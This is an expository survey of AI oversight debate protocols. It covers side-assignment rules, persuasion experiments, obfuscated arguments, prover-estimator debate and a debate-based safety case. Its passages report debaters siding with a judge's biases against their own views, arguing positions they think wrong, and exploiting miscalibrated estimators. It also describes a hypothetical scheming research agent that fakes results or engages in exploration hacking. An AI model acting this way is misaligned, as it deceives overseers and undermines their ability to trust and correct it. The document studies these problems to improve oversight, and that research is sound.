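The rules of an oversight debate have to settle what a debater may do if it thinks its opponent is right. Four rules are possible:

- Fixed sides: the experimenters assign each debater an answer, which it defends throughout.
- Chosen sides: each debater picks its own answer at the start and cannot switch.
- Optional agreement: one debater proposes an answer, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Neither can switch afterwards.
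- Concession: the debaters start with their own answers, and each may adopt the other's during the debate.

### One mistake under four rules

Suppose a model answers 560 to the gem puzzle because it subtracted 35 twice. Its opponent is a copy of the same model, and the judge again can't work out the whole sum. The experimenters don't know the right answer either, so if sides are fixed, they tell the first model to argue that 560 is right and the opponent to argue that it is wrong.

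| Rule | If the opponent notices the extra subtraction | If the opponent makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sides | It shows the judge the clause about emeralds, and the first model goes on defending 560 | It must still attack 560, so it may find the error or invent a bad objection |
| Chosen sides | It picks 595 and shows the judge the clause, and the first model goes on defending 560 | Both pick 560, and the judge hears no objection |
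| Optional agreement | It disagrees and shows the judge the clause, and the first model goes on defending 560 | It agrees, and the judge hears two models support 560 |
| Concession | The first model may switch to 595, or the opponent may give in and switch to 560 | Both start and finish with 560 |

When both copies of a model make the same mistake, only keeping their sides fixed guarantees that one of them will object. Allowing concession can produce the best result, with both models explaining to the judge why the answer is 595. But it is also the only rule under which a debater that starts with the right answer can abandon it.

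### The case for fixed sides

The case for fixed sides rests on two premises:

1. A judge decides better after hearing the best case for each answer.
2. A judge should not have to trust what a debater says about its own view.

If a debater could agree with its opponent, the judge might never hear the case against a popular mistake. If the judge relied on debaters to say which answer they believed, a dishonest model could lie. With fixed sides, the judge knows that each debater will support its assigned answer, so it has to decide based on the arguments.

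One reply to the first premise is that a model may not make the best case for an answer it thinks is wrong. Jiang and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback often refuse to argue for incorrect positions. Others accept the task but admit or hint that their assigned answer is wrong, which Khan and colleagues called self-defeating behaviour. In 2024, GPT-4 did this by default on abstract algebra questions, even when told to stick to its assigned answer. A series of prompts almost eliminated the problem by having GPT-4 think of mistakes that could lead to the wrong answer, pick one, and write out the resulting solution as a confident student would.

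Debaters that undermine their own case make fixed sides look better in experiments than they might be in practice. If the second debater in our example says "admittedly, the puzzle subtracts 35 only once", the judge will reach the right answer without having to see through a false argument. A model trying to deceive the judge would not admit this. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that honesty training may have weakened the debaters defending wrong answers in their 2024 experiments, and they suggest repeating the work with models trained only to be helpful.

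Under the second premise, the judge needs someone to challenge each answer, but experimenters can arrange this without assigning the first answer. They could let one model propose its own answer and require another to oppose it. The first model's choice would also give the judge useful information, since a strong model's own answer is usually better than one picked at random. The judge can't learn which answer is right from the assignment when sides are split evenly between a right and a wrong answer.

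Another objection, from a February 2026 post by Elasky and Nakasako, is that developers shouldn't train models to argue deliberately for wrong positions. A defender of fixed sides could reply that lawyers do this without becoming generally dishonest, and that everyone in the debate knows the sides are assigned. Experiments with untrained debaters can't show whether a model would confine the habit to debates.

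### If debaters choose their sides

The argument for letting debaters choose their side starts from the 2018 proposal's claim that truth is easier to defend. If that is true, choosing the honest answer would give a debater the best chance of winning.

Some evidence supports the starting claim. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters separately on defending right answers and on defending wrong ones, and all five did better with right answers. However, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill. One would hope to see it grow if debate is to work for more capable models.

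The conclusion also requires a judge without strong prior views. Suppose a debater assigns an 80% probability to the answer being 595 and 20% to it being 560. It expects to win 60% of debates when it defends the right answer and 40% when it defends the wrong one. Its chance of winning is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% with 595 and 44% with 560. But if the judge already leans towards 560, and this moves each chance by 10 percentage points, the debater has a 46% chance with 595 and a 54% chance with 560. If its only goal is to win, it should defend 560, even though it considers that answer probably wrong.

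In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make this kind of choice. They first asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and dropped any question on which rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145.

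Before a debate, researchers told a model about a judge whose character conflicted with its view and asked it to choose a side to defend. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, might face a vindictive judge who sympathised with vigilantes. All four models frequently chose the judge's side over their own, but they rarely chose against their own view when the prompt did not describe the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often when they would be arguing unopposed, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they would face an opponent.

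Free choice therefore doesn't guarantee that a debater will defend what it believes. Withholding information about the judge could help, but this would be hard to maintain in training, where a model can learn the judge's preferences from thousands of verdicts. The questions had no agreed answers, so the models had no factual reason to expect their own side to be easier to defend. Models might be less willing to switch sides on a question like the gem puzzle, where a simple check can expose a bad argument.

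### Does believing an answer help a debater win?

Carro and colleagues then ran the debates with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, and told it to be objective instead of giving it a character. All four debating models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. This seems to support the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth, at least if lying means arguing for something one doesn't believe.

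Another possible explanation is that debaters defending their own views won because the judge already shared those views, even if their arguments were no better. When the same question came up repeatedly with different debaters, the judge usually chose the same side, with 84.5% agreement in debates where both sides spoke at once. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior views played a substantial role. Language models tend to share many moral views, so a debater defending its own view was probably often defending the judge's too.

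Another of their results fits this explanation. They had GPT-5-chat compare single arguments that a model had written for and against its own view, without telling GPT-5-chat which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the other side more. Models won more often when defending their own views, but they seemed to write better arguments for the opposite ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI.

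A study could separate the two explanations by measuring the judge's views beforehand and looking only at debates in which the judge disagreed with the debater. If models still did better when defending their own views, belief itself would seem to help. For now, the result is weak evidence that a judge can detect insincerity.

### A chosen answer and a forced opponent

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues studied "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it. They compared this with "open consultancy", where a single model defends its preferred answer without an opponent. The researchers reused debates with assigned sides and treated a debater as having chosen its side if its assigned answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly, so the debaters did not make a live choice.

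In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made them slightly less likely to accept right answers but much less likely to accept wrong ones.

Whether an opponent makes the judge more accurate overall depends on how often the first model is wrong. Suppose an opponent lowers the judge's accuracy by 10 percentage points when the model is right and raises it by 30 when the model is wrong. If the model is wrong a quarter of the time, these effects cancel out (0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 30). If it is wrong less often, the opponent lowers overall accuracy. This may explain why open consultancy led to more accurate judgments than debate when the models could read a text hidden from the judge, since those models were presumably right more often. On most of the other tasks, the two methods were about equal.

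If the verdicts are used to train a model, however, accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model to repeat the mistake rather than just wasting a useful example. An opponent may therefore be worthwhile if it leads the judge to accept fewer wrong answers, even if the judge's overall accuracy doesn't improve.

Kenton and colleagues suggested testing debates in which both sides have a real choice. Elasky and Nakasako's experiments came close to this. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a solution to a programming task and argued for it to a judge, GPT-5-nano, which could rule that both were right or both were wrong. When both solutions were wrong, the judge gave the correct verdict 11% of the time, compared with 62% when the debaters argued without responding to each other.

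Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right. The exchange changed 21% of the verdicts the judge would have given from the solutions alone, and 76% of these changes made the verdict worse. Debaters who choose their sides can defend two different wrong answers, and then neither has a reason to tell the judge that both are wrong.

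### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues changed the format three months later. A proposer wrote one solution, and a critic decided whether it was correct before either made a speech. The judge then labelled the solution right or wrong. The researchers compared this format with open consultancy.

The results are in macro-F1, which averages two scores between 0 and 100, one for how well the judge identifies right solutions and one for how well it identifies wrong ones. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution itself instead of summarising what it had read.

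| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

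The critic helped three of the five judges. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points but remained statistically significant. A second independent consultant did not close the gap on the coding tasks, so the benefit there did not come just from more computation.

Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and if the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held for the three critic-judge pairs that improved and failed for the other two. With only five pairs, the experiment can't show whether one condition would have been enough. Each critic came from the same model family as its judge, so the two may have missed the same errors.

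Macro-F1 can also favour debate because it tends to penalise judges that accept most solutions. If half of all solutions are right, a judge that guesses at random scores 50 if it accepts half of them but only about 40 if it accepts 90%. Consultancy makes judges more willing to accept solutions, which could lower their scores even if they were no worse at telling right from wrong. But this can't explain the whole result. For the judges that improved, the critic reduced the rate at which they accepted wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected right ones stayed about the same. If these judges had only become less willing to accept solutions, they would have rejected more right ones too.

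### Is it still adversarial?

One objection to optional agreement is that it abandons the central idea of oversight debate. Nothing in this experiment rewards the critic for finding a flaw. The critic works like an assistant grader whose report the judge reads. When critics helped, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critics', so the judges had become about as reliable as the critics. That is useful when the critic is honest, but the experiment does not show what would happen if the critic tried to get the judge to accept a wrong answer.

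The critics' errors show the same weakness. When they erred, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions and seldom made up objections to correct ones. In our example, the critic would be more likely to miss the extra subtraction than to object to a correct sum. A critic that had to argue against every solution would look harder for errors, but it would also attack correct ones.

Optional agreement can be defended because Elasky and colleagues were testing how to label answers with existing models, and they don't claim to have tested a complete safety method. A cooperative critic is realistic for that purpose and takes few resources. They also found that rebuttals added almost nothing. For the pairs that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether it saw the whole debate or only the opening speeches. Allowing concessions during the rebuttals would probably have made little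 difference to these judges.

A different reward could restore some of the critic's incentive to search. For example, the proposer and critic could compete for points only when they disagree, and both could lose points if they agree on a wrong answer. Detecting these errors requires either a judge that can sometimes reject an agreed answer or occasional checks by an expert.

A simpler approach is to reward the critic for opposing the solution, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The critic's reward was 1 − r, where r was the share of the judge's votes that accepted the solution. One of their prompts told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic still got a higher reward for persuading the judge to reject them.

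### The case for concession

A concession can save the judge work. If both debaters in the gem puzzle agree that there are 140 rubies, the judge can skip that part of the sum and look only at the clause about emeralds. If the debater defending 560 then concedes the whole question, the judge may need to check only that clause.

In Disagreement Resolution, a method by Jiang and colleagues, a debater identifies the premise or step in dispute at each turn, then either keeps its answer or adopts its opponent's.

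A simplified version of their analysis shows when this improves on fixed sides. Suppose the debaters start with one right and one wrong answer. Let T be the chance that they agree on the right answer and A the chance that they agree on the wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". The judge accepts any agreed answer. If the debaters still disagree, it picks the right one with probability q, which is also its accuracy under fixed sides. With concession, its accuracy is

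T + (1 − T − A)q.

This is higher than q when T / (T + A) > q, so concession helps if the debaters are right more often when they agree than the judge is when they disagree.

For example, suppose the debaters agree on the right answer in 50% of debates and on the wrong one in 20%, and the judge is right 60% of the time when they disagree. Concession raises accuracy from 60% to 50 + 0.3 × 60 = 68%. If they instead agreed on the right answer in 35% of debates and on the wrong one in 35%, accuracy would fall to 53%.

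This makes Jiang and colleagues' result, 62.1% accuracy against 49.2% for standard debate, less impressive. They tested only questions on which the debaters began with different answers, one of them right, so picking one at random would have scored 50%. Standard debate did no better than that, so concession could improve on it if slightly more than half of the agreements were right. If the judge were right 80% of the time under fixed sides, concession could improve on it only if more than 80% of the agreements were right.

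Jiang and colleagues also conclude that when debaters usually agree, the result depends mainly on the debaters and hardly at all on the judge's ability. They present this as an advantage for weak judges. It is one if, as they assume, the debaters are honest and well calibrated, but it also means that the judge provides little oversight. They grant that both their method and standard debate are vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model.

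### Three objections to concession

The first objection is that copies of a model may start with the same mistake, so that neither has anything to concede. We can't tell how often this would happen from the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, because they left out questions on which the debaters started in agreement. One remedy is to assign a critic to attack any answer the debaters agree on from the start.

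Debaters may also agree too readily. The more often a debater concedes when it is right, the less a judge should learn from its concessions. In the DuET-PD test by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4o changed 85.3% of its wrong answers and 51.1% of its right ones after three persuasive appeals. If it conceded at the same rates in a debate, a concession would multiply the odds that its first answer was wrong by only 85.3 / 51.1, or about 1.7. If it still gave up 85.3% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones, the multiplier would be about 17.

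When models agree too easily, it is also harder to tell which answers need checking. In the experiment on judging code, Shu tested a rule that could overturn the majority only when the vote was close. The rule raised accuracy by 0.69 percentage points when applied before the models debated, and every change it made was correct. After one round of debate, no votes were close, so the rule had no effect. A version that could overturn any majority was correct in only a third of its changes and lowered accuracy by 0.34 points.

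The simplest response is to record each debater's answer before the exchange and show it to the judge. If the debaters began with 560 and 595 but both now say 560, the judge can ask why one of them switched. Early disagreement can also expose a faulty question. Elasky and Nakasako's debaters often disagreed because a programming task was ambiguous, which led the researchers to find unclear instructions in 208 of 1,140 tasks.

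The remaining objection is that a debater that loses nothing by agreeing has less reason to search for flaws. Suppose the winner of a debate scores 1, the loser scores 0 and a debater that concedes scores c. A debater then gains by conceding only when its chance of winning is below c. If c is 0, it has no reason to concede, and if c is 0.5, the weaker side should always concede at once. A small reward, such as c = 0.2, would encourage debaters to give up cases they are unlikely to win while leaving them a reason to look for objections.

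But p is the chance that the judge will side with the debater, not the chance that the debater is right, and debaters tend to overestimate it. Most of Prasad and Nguyen's overconfident debaters would probably have turned down a reward of 0.2 for conceding.

### When changing one's mind has a cost

In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens when an argument can force a debater to change its own position. Their model has no judge and no winner. Two debaters each want to hold true beliefs but prefer not to change their minds, and a debater's payoff is

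u = w·v − d,

where v is the number of true beliefs it holds at the end, d is the number of times it has changed a belief, and w is how much it values truth. A debater with w = 3 would accept up to three changes of mind to gain one true belief.

A position is a list of which propositions are true and which are false. An argument such as "p, therefore q" rules out every position in which p is true and q is false. A debater whose position has been ruled out moves to one that remains possible, changing as few beliefs as it can.

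In the gem puzzle, for example, three propositions are true: there are 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems. Suppose a debater believes only the first, and its opponent argues that if there are 140 rubies, there must be 280 emeralds. The debater can restore consistency with one change, either by accepting that there are 280 emeralds or by giving up its belief that there are 140 rubies. If it picks at random, it ends up with two true beliefs or none. It still has one true belief on average, but changing its mind subtracts 1 from its payoff, so its expected payoff falls from w to w − 1.

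A longer debate can make the change worthwhile. If further arguments lead the debater to all three truths by the shortest route, it will have changed its mind twice in the good case and four times in the bad one, or three times on average. Its expected payoff is then 3w − 3, which is better than refusing to debate if w is above 1.5. (A real debater would reread the puzzle instead of choosing at random, so it would do better than this.)

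Each debater would therefore prefer the other to make the disruptive arguments. Handfield and colleagues compare 16 ways of choosing arguments, plus the option of refusing to debate. With the "bold" strategies, every argument forces someone to change position, unless the beliefs in question are already true. In one of these, a debater argues from claims it believes to claims it doesn't, which exposes contradictions in its own position. "Compromising" strategies draw on both debaters' beliefs and force changes less reliably.

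They look for equilibria, where neither debater would gain by switching strategy alone. In fairly long debates about three propositions, they find the following:

- With a low value on truth (w = 2.5), every equilibrium has at least one debater refusing to take part, so no debate occurs.
- With a moderate value (w = 4.5), one debater can be bold while the other compromises and benefits from its work.
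- With a high value (w = 9.5), both can be bold, which is best for accuracy.

Mutual refusal is an equilibrium in all three cases, because a debater can't start a debate alone. It becomes more common if debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, since a debate may then lead them away from the truth.

Valuing truth more does not always make debaters more accurate. For some values of w, each debater must choose among its strategies at random, with probabilities that give the other no reason to prefer one strategy. As both value truth more, they less often use the strategies that help their opponent, and the pair's accuracy falls.

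The model helps to show how the four rules differ. With fixed sides, a debater's reward doesn't depend on its own beliefs, so it loses nothing by exposing a contradiction in them if that helps its case. If debaters can concede, a debater might avoid arguments that could force it to switch sides, because its own position is at stake. A critic that is free to agree can avoid the work of criticizing by endorsing everything.

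Whether anything like the cost d applies to language models depends on how they are trained. Models presumably lack people's reluctance to change their answers, but a reward for consistency, or a rule that counts switching as a loss, would have the same effect. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study had no such incentive, and probably endorsed wrong solutions simply because they missed the errors.

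### Combining the rules

Different rules can apply to different parts of a debate. One model could choose an answer, and a critic would then have to argue against that answer. Both could concede individual points to narrow the dispute, but neither could abandon its side in front of the judge. Each would also privately record its own answer before and after the debate, and these records would not affect its reward.

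In the gem puzzle, the proposer would defend 560 and the critic would have to look for an error. The proposer could admit that the puzzle doesn't subtract 35 from the emeralds, which would make the judge's decision easy. If the critic found none, it could accept each line of the sum, and the judge would learn that a model told to attack the answer had no specific objection. The private answers would indicate whether the exchange had persuaded either model, though the judge would have to allow that they might be false.

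The order of speeches would matter too. When debaters took turns speaking in Carro and colleagues' study, the second speaker won more often than chance would predict in all but one pairing of models. A critic that always spoke last might therefore win without a good objection, so the proposer should have a chance to reply.

None of these experiments tested this combination. Its main weakness is that a critic forced to attack a right answer may persuade the judge to reject it. The combination is therefore most suitable when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. If the proposer is nearly always right and someone only needs a quick label, a critic free to agree may do better.

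## Knowing that a claim is wrong without finding the error

A critic that has no specific objection to an answer may still have good reason to think the answer is wrong. For example, fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors, and no one knows a fast way to find them. A debater can therefore be sure that a number has factors without being able to name one.

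Oversight debate relies on each debater to point out the false step in its opponent's argument, which a debater may be unable to do even when it knows the claim is wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They had people debate physics questions before judges who knew less physics, and found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find.

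### A hundred steps and one mistake

Suppose a number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Only one of these 100 claims is false. The honest debater has run a fast primality test, so it knows that one of them must be false. But the factor is equally likely to be in any range, so the honest debater has to admit that each claim, taken alone, is 99% likely to be true.

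If the judge has time to check ten ranges, there is a 90% chance that all ten steps will be true. If instead the number is prime and the opponent falsely insists that there is a mistake, all ten steps will also be true. A judge who started undecided should therefore be only about 53% confident in the argument after ten successful checks.

If an honest debater can't find the false step, that is a reason to concede only to the extent that it would have found a mistake if there were one. Suppose its test is slightly unreliable and leaves it 95% sure that the number has factors. If it searches ten of the 100 ranges and finds nothing, its confidence should fall only to 94.5% by Bayes's rule, because it would probably have found nothing anyway. If it searches 90 ranges without finding a factor, its confidence should fall to about 66%. The gem puzzle has only three lines of arithmetic, so a careful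 search that finds no mistake is strong evidence that the argument is correct.

If debaters had to concede whenever they could not name a false step, a dishonest debater could win by making its arguments long. But if a debater could win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, every long argument would lose, including the honest ones.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect factoring itself to cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why nobody should expect to find the factor. They were more worried by their physics debates, where the dishonest arguments had no comparable feature for the honest debater to point out. In their general recipe for such arguments, a debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, the first assertion is wrong if A is false, and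 the second is wrong if A is true. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, and after seven rounds it has 128 assertions, only one of which is false.

Honest arguments can be just as delicate. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two, and each already had around 30 claims. The debaters' confidence in a final claim never differed by more than about four percentage points (100% against 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in such a claim to favour the honest side.

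One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) designs debates of this kind that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version people can check may be far too long to write, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

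### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the second debater a different job. Instead of finding the false step, it only has to say how likely each step is to be true. The debate works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
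2. The prover says whether the probability is too high, too low or about right. It also divides the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. It can therefore say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
4. A random draw from these probabilities labels each subclaim true or false, and a rule agreed in advance works out what the labels imply for the main claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference goes the other way.
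5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues on that subclaim and the estimator's probability for it.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, a human judges it, and the verdict replaces the random draw.

In each round the prover earns w·a·(m − p), and the estimator loses the same amount. p is the disputed probability, m is 1 if the draw or verdict comes out true and 0 if false, and a is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The weight w grows each round, so an estimator can't lie early and make up for it by telling the truth later.

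In the example with 100 ranges, the estimator gives a probability of 0 that the number is prime and treats exactly one of the 100 steps as false. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in the first round. The prover must then pick a range, and the estimator has given each one a 99% chance of containing no factor. For simplicity, suppose a human can check the chosen range. If the prover claims that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. Claiming that 99% is too high also averages zero. The dishonest prover can't gain from its false step because it can't locate that step either.

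The estimator has to specify how the steps are related. If it treated them as independent, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all 100 are true would be 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). This would contradict its first estimate of 0, and a prover that had called that estimate too low would be rewarded.

### What the theorem needs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, if an honest prover can answer all of its own subclaims and its argument is stable, it can guarantee itself a minimum reward whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that often lies therefore earns less than one that tells the truth. The second result doesn't require stability, but it holds only on average over many questions.

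An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about its main claim. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, someone would have to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. In the argument about factors, one false step is enough to overturn the conclusion. If each of the 100 steps has a 1% chance of being the false one, the conclusion can be certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

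In a debate with one division into subclaims and rewards set for ρ = 4, an honest prover facing an honest estimator earns 1/16, or 0.0625. If the main claim is true but the estimator lies and gives it a probability of 0, the prover loses that initial 0.0625. In the argument about studies, the estimator must back up its lie by casting 25% doubt on each supporting study. The prover picks one, the human confirms it, and the prover gains 0.25, so the estimator loses more by lying than it gains. If the argument is instead 100 true steps, the estimator needs to cast only 1% doubt on each. The prover then gains only 0.01, less than the 0.0625 it lost, so the estimator benefits from lying.

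An honest prover whose only argument is all-or-nothing therefore does about as badly as a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to fail. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a language that a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, summarised the protocol for a forum, where Barnes replied that it does not solve the examples in her original post. Her problem was to tell a long, delicate honest argument from an obfuscated one, and the protocol rejects both. She also thought that obfuscated arguments might turn out to be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a sturdier argument for what they know. (The original version of the main theorem contained an error in how it defined stability, which three researchers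 found and corrected. The definition above is the corrected one.)

The estimator doesn't need to locate mistakes, but it does need three other things:

- **Unpredictable errors.** The prover must not be able to tell in which direction the estimator's probabilities are wrong.
- **More computation than the prover.** The bound grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each division. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so a real debate would reach 100 steps through repeated small divisions.
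- **The prover's knowledge.** If the prover knew which range contained the factor, it could pick that range, say that 99% was too high and gain 0.99, even though its main claim was false. Irving explained in the forum discussion that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones.

The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't show how to train one. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting any error that the prover could exploit, but each correction requires the true answers, which would take an exponential amount of computation to find.

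### A simpler protocol for the same arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate that does not use the estimator's probabilities. The first debater divides its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, ρ, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d rounds, a human judges whether the first debater was right about the last subclaim.

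Suppose the first debater says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when in fact no more than 49 do. It must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random exposes a lie about 26% of the time. If it says that only 50 papers support the claim, being wrong about one could overturn the majority, and the second debater can object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error. Either way, the second debater needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers, but not which ones were misrepresented.

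This protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantees hold for every question, not just on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the estimator's best strategy in the earlier protocol may depend on the prover in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier, though they report no experiments.

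The protocol may still need many runs. A single run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 64, and at that rate it would take about 190 runs to catch a false answer 95% of the time. This is far fewer than the 970,299 final claims in the full argument if each claim divides into 99. But the protocol doesn't reduce the work for the argument with 100 ranges, because dividing it in half seven times gives ρ = 2 at each step, and 2⁷ is 128, which is more than 100.

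Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on a given argument if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but no knowledge of how they reach them. They also assume that those verdicts are right, that everyone accepts the rule for combining subclaims, and that an honest first debater can find a stable argument and answer every part of it. Debate protocols therefore still can't handle Barnes's long, delicate arguments, unless a future protocol can exploit something about human judgement or the debaters' own knowledge.

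### Probabilities as moves in a game

Prover-estimator debate uses a model's probabilities without assuming that the model reports them candidly. If an estimator gives 90% to subclaims that are true only 70% of the time, a prover that detects this can mark the estimates as too high and gain 0.2 on average from each final verdict. The estimator loses the same amount, so it has an incentive to correct its probabilities.

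Whether a debater gains from overstating its confidence depends on how it is rewarded. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose number was closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. They instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true but about 5.3 lower when it is false, so it does worse on average.

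A good rule makes accurate probabilities the best strategy, but a model still has to learn to produce them. Prasad and Nguyen measured overconfidence in debaters, but their result doesn't show whether models can learn this. Their debaters had no training in this kind of game, and they bet on whether they would win, not on whether particular claims were true. Li and colleagues' protocol doesn't require models to learn this, because it uses probabilities only to choose which subclaim to check, and anyone can repeat the calculation that produces them.

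### Where a safety case depends on training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an isolated data centre, and its developers train it with a method such as prover-estimator debate. The argument makes four claims:

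1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers at most a small share of the time.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent can't do unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The theorems about debate mainly support the second claim. The first also needs evidence that training found the right strategies. Training may settle on a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve with small changes, even though a very different strategy would do better. Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. They don't yet know how to rule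 this out, and they say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

Systematic miscalibration could undermine the first two claims. With the estimator that gives 90% when it should give 70%, a prover in the debate with rewards set for ρ = 4 could gain 0.2 by exploiting the error, compared with the 0.0625 it gets for agreeing with an honest estimator. It could do this even if its own answer to the main question was wrong, so training would reward it more for exploiting the estimator than for being right.

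Further training should correct this error as long as the prover keeps exploiting it. Buhl and colleagues suggest, as one check, training the estimator further while the prover stays fixed. If the prover's reward then falls, the debaters had not reached equilibrium. But if both debaters are copies of one model and share the same overconfidence, the prover might never try saying "too high". Their rewards would then level off, and the developers could mistake this for success.

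Even perfect training won't help if the human judges are biased. Irving gives the example of automated safety research, where people like to believe a new safety method will work. Suppose judges accept 90% of such claims when only 60% are true. An estimator that outputs 90% perfectly predicts how often judges accept the claims and earns the best possible reward, but it is 30 percentage points too confident that the methods work. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training, but not systematic ones like this.

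A higher error rate would also threaten the fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before its developers reset the data centre, and sabotage would require 50 bad ones. At an error rate of 1%, the agent would take about 10 bad actions, too few for sabotage, but at 6% it would take about 60, which is enough. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about these errors because a scheming agent could save them for places where judges can't detect them.

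The safety case also defines honesty as giving correct answers, which doesn't cover every risk. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can answer honestly and follow the rules but still disclose information in the transcript that it should not.

Buhl and colleagues expect their argument to work with other debate protocols. If developers used Li and colleagues' protocol, they would no longer need a calibrated estimator, though biased judges would remain a problem. The first debater would still have to learn to answer honestly, and a single debate would give it little incentive to do so, because each run would have a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer.

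## How the judge's change of mind shapes the debaters

In oversight debate, the judge is the participant that has to revise its position. When developers use debate for training, the judge's verdict also determines the debaters' rewards, so the debaters learn to do whatever changes the judge's mind.

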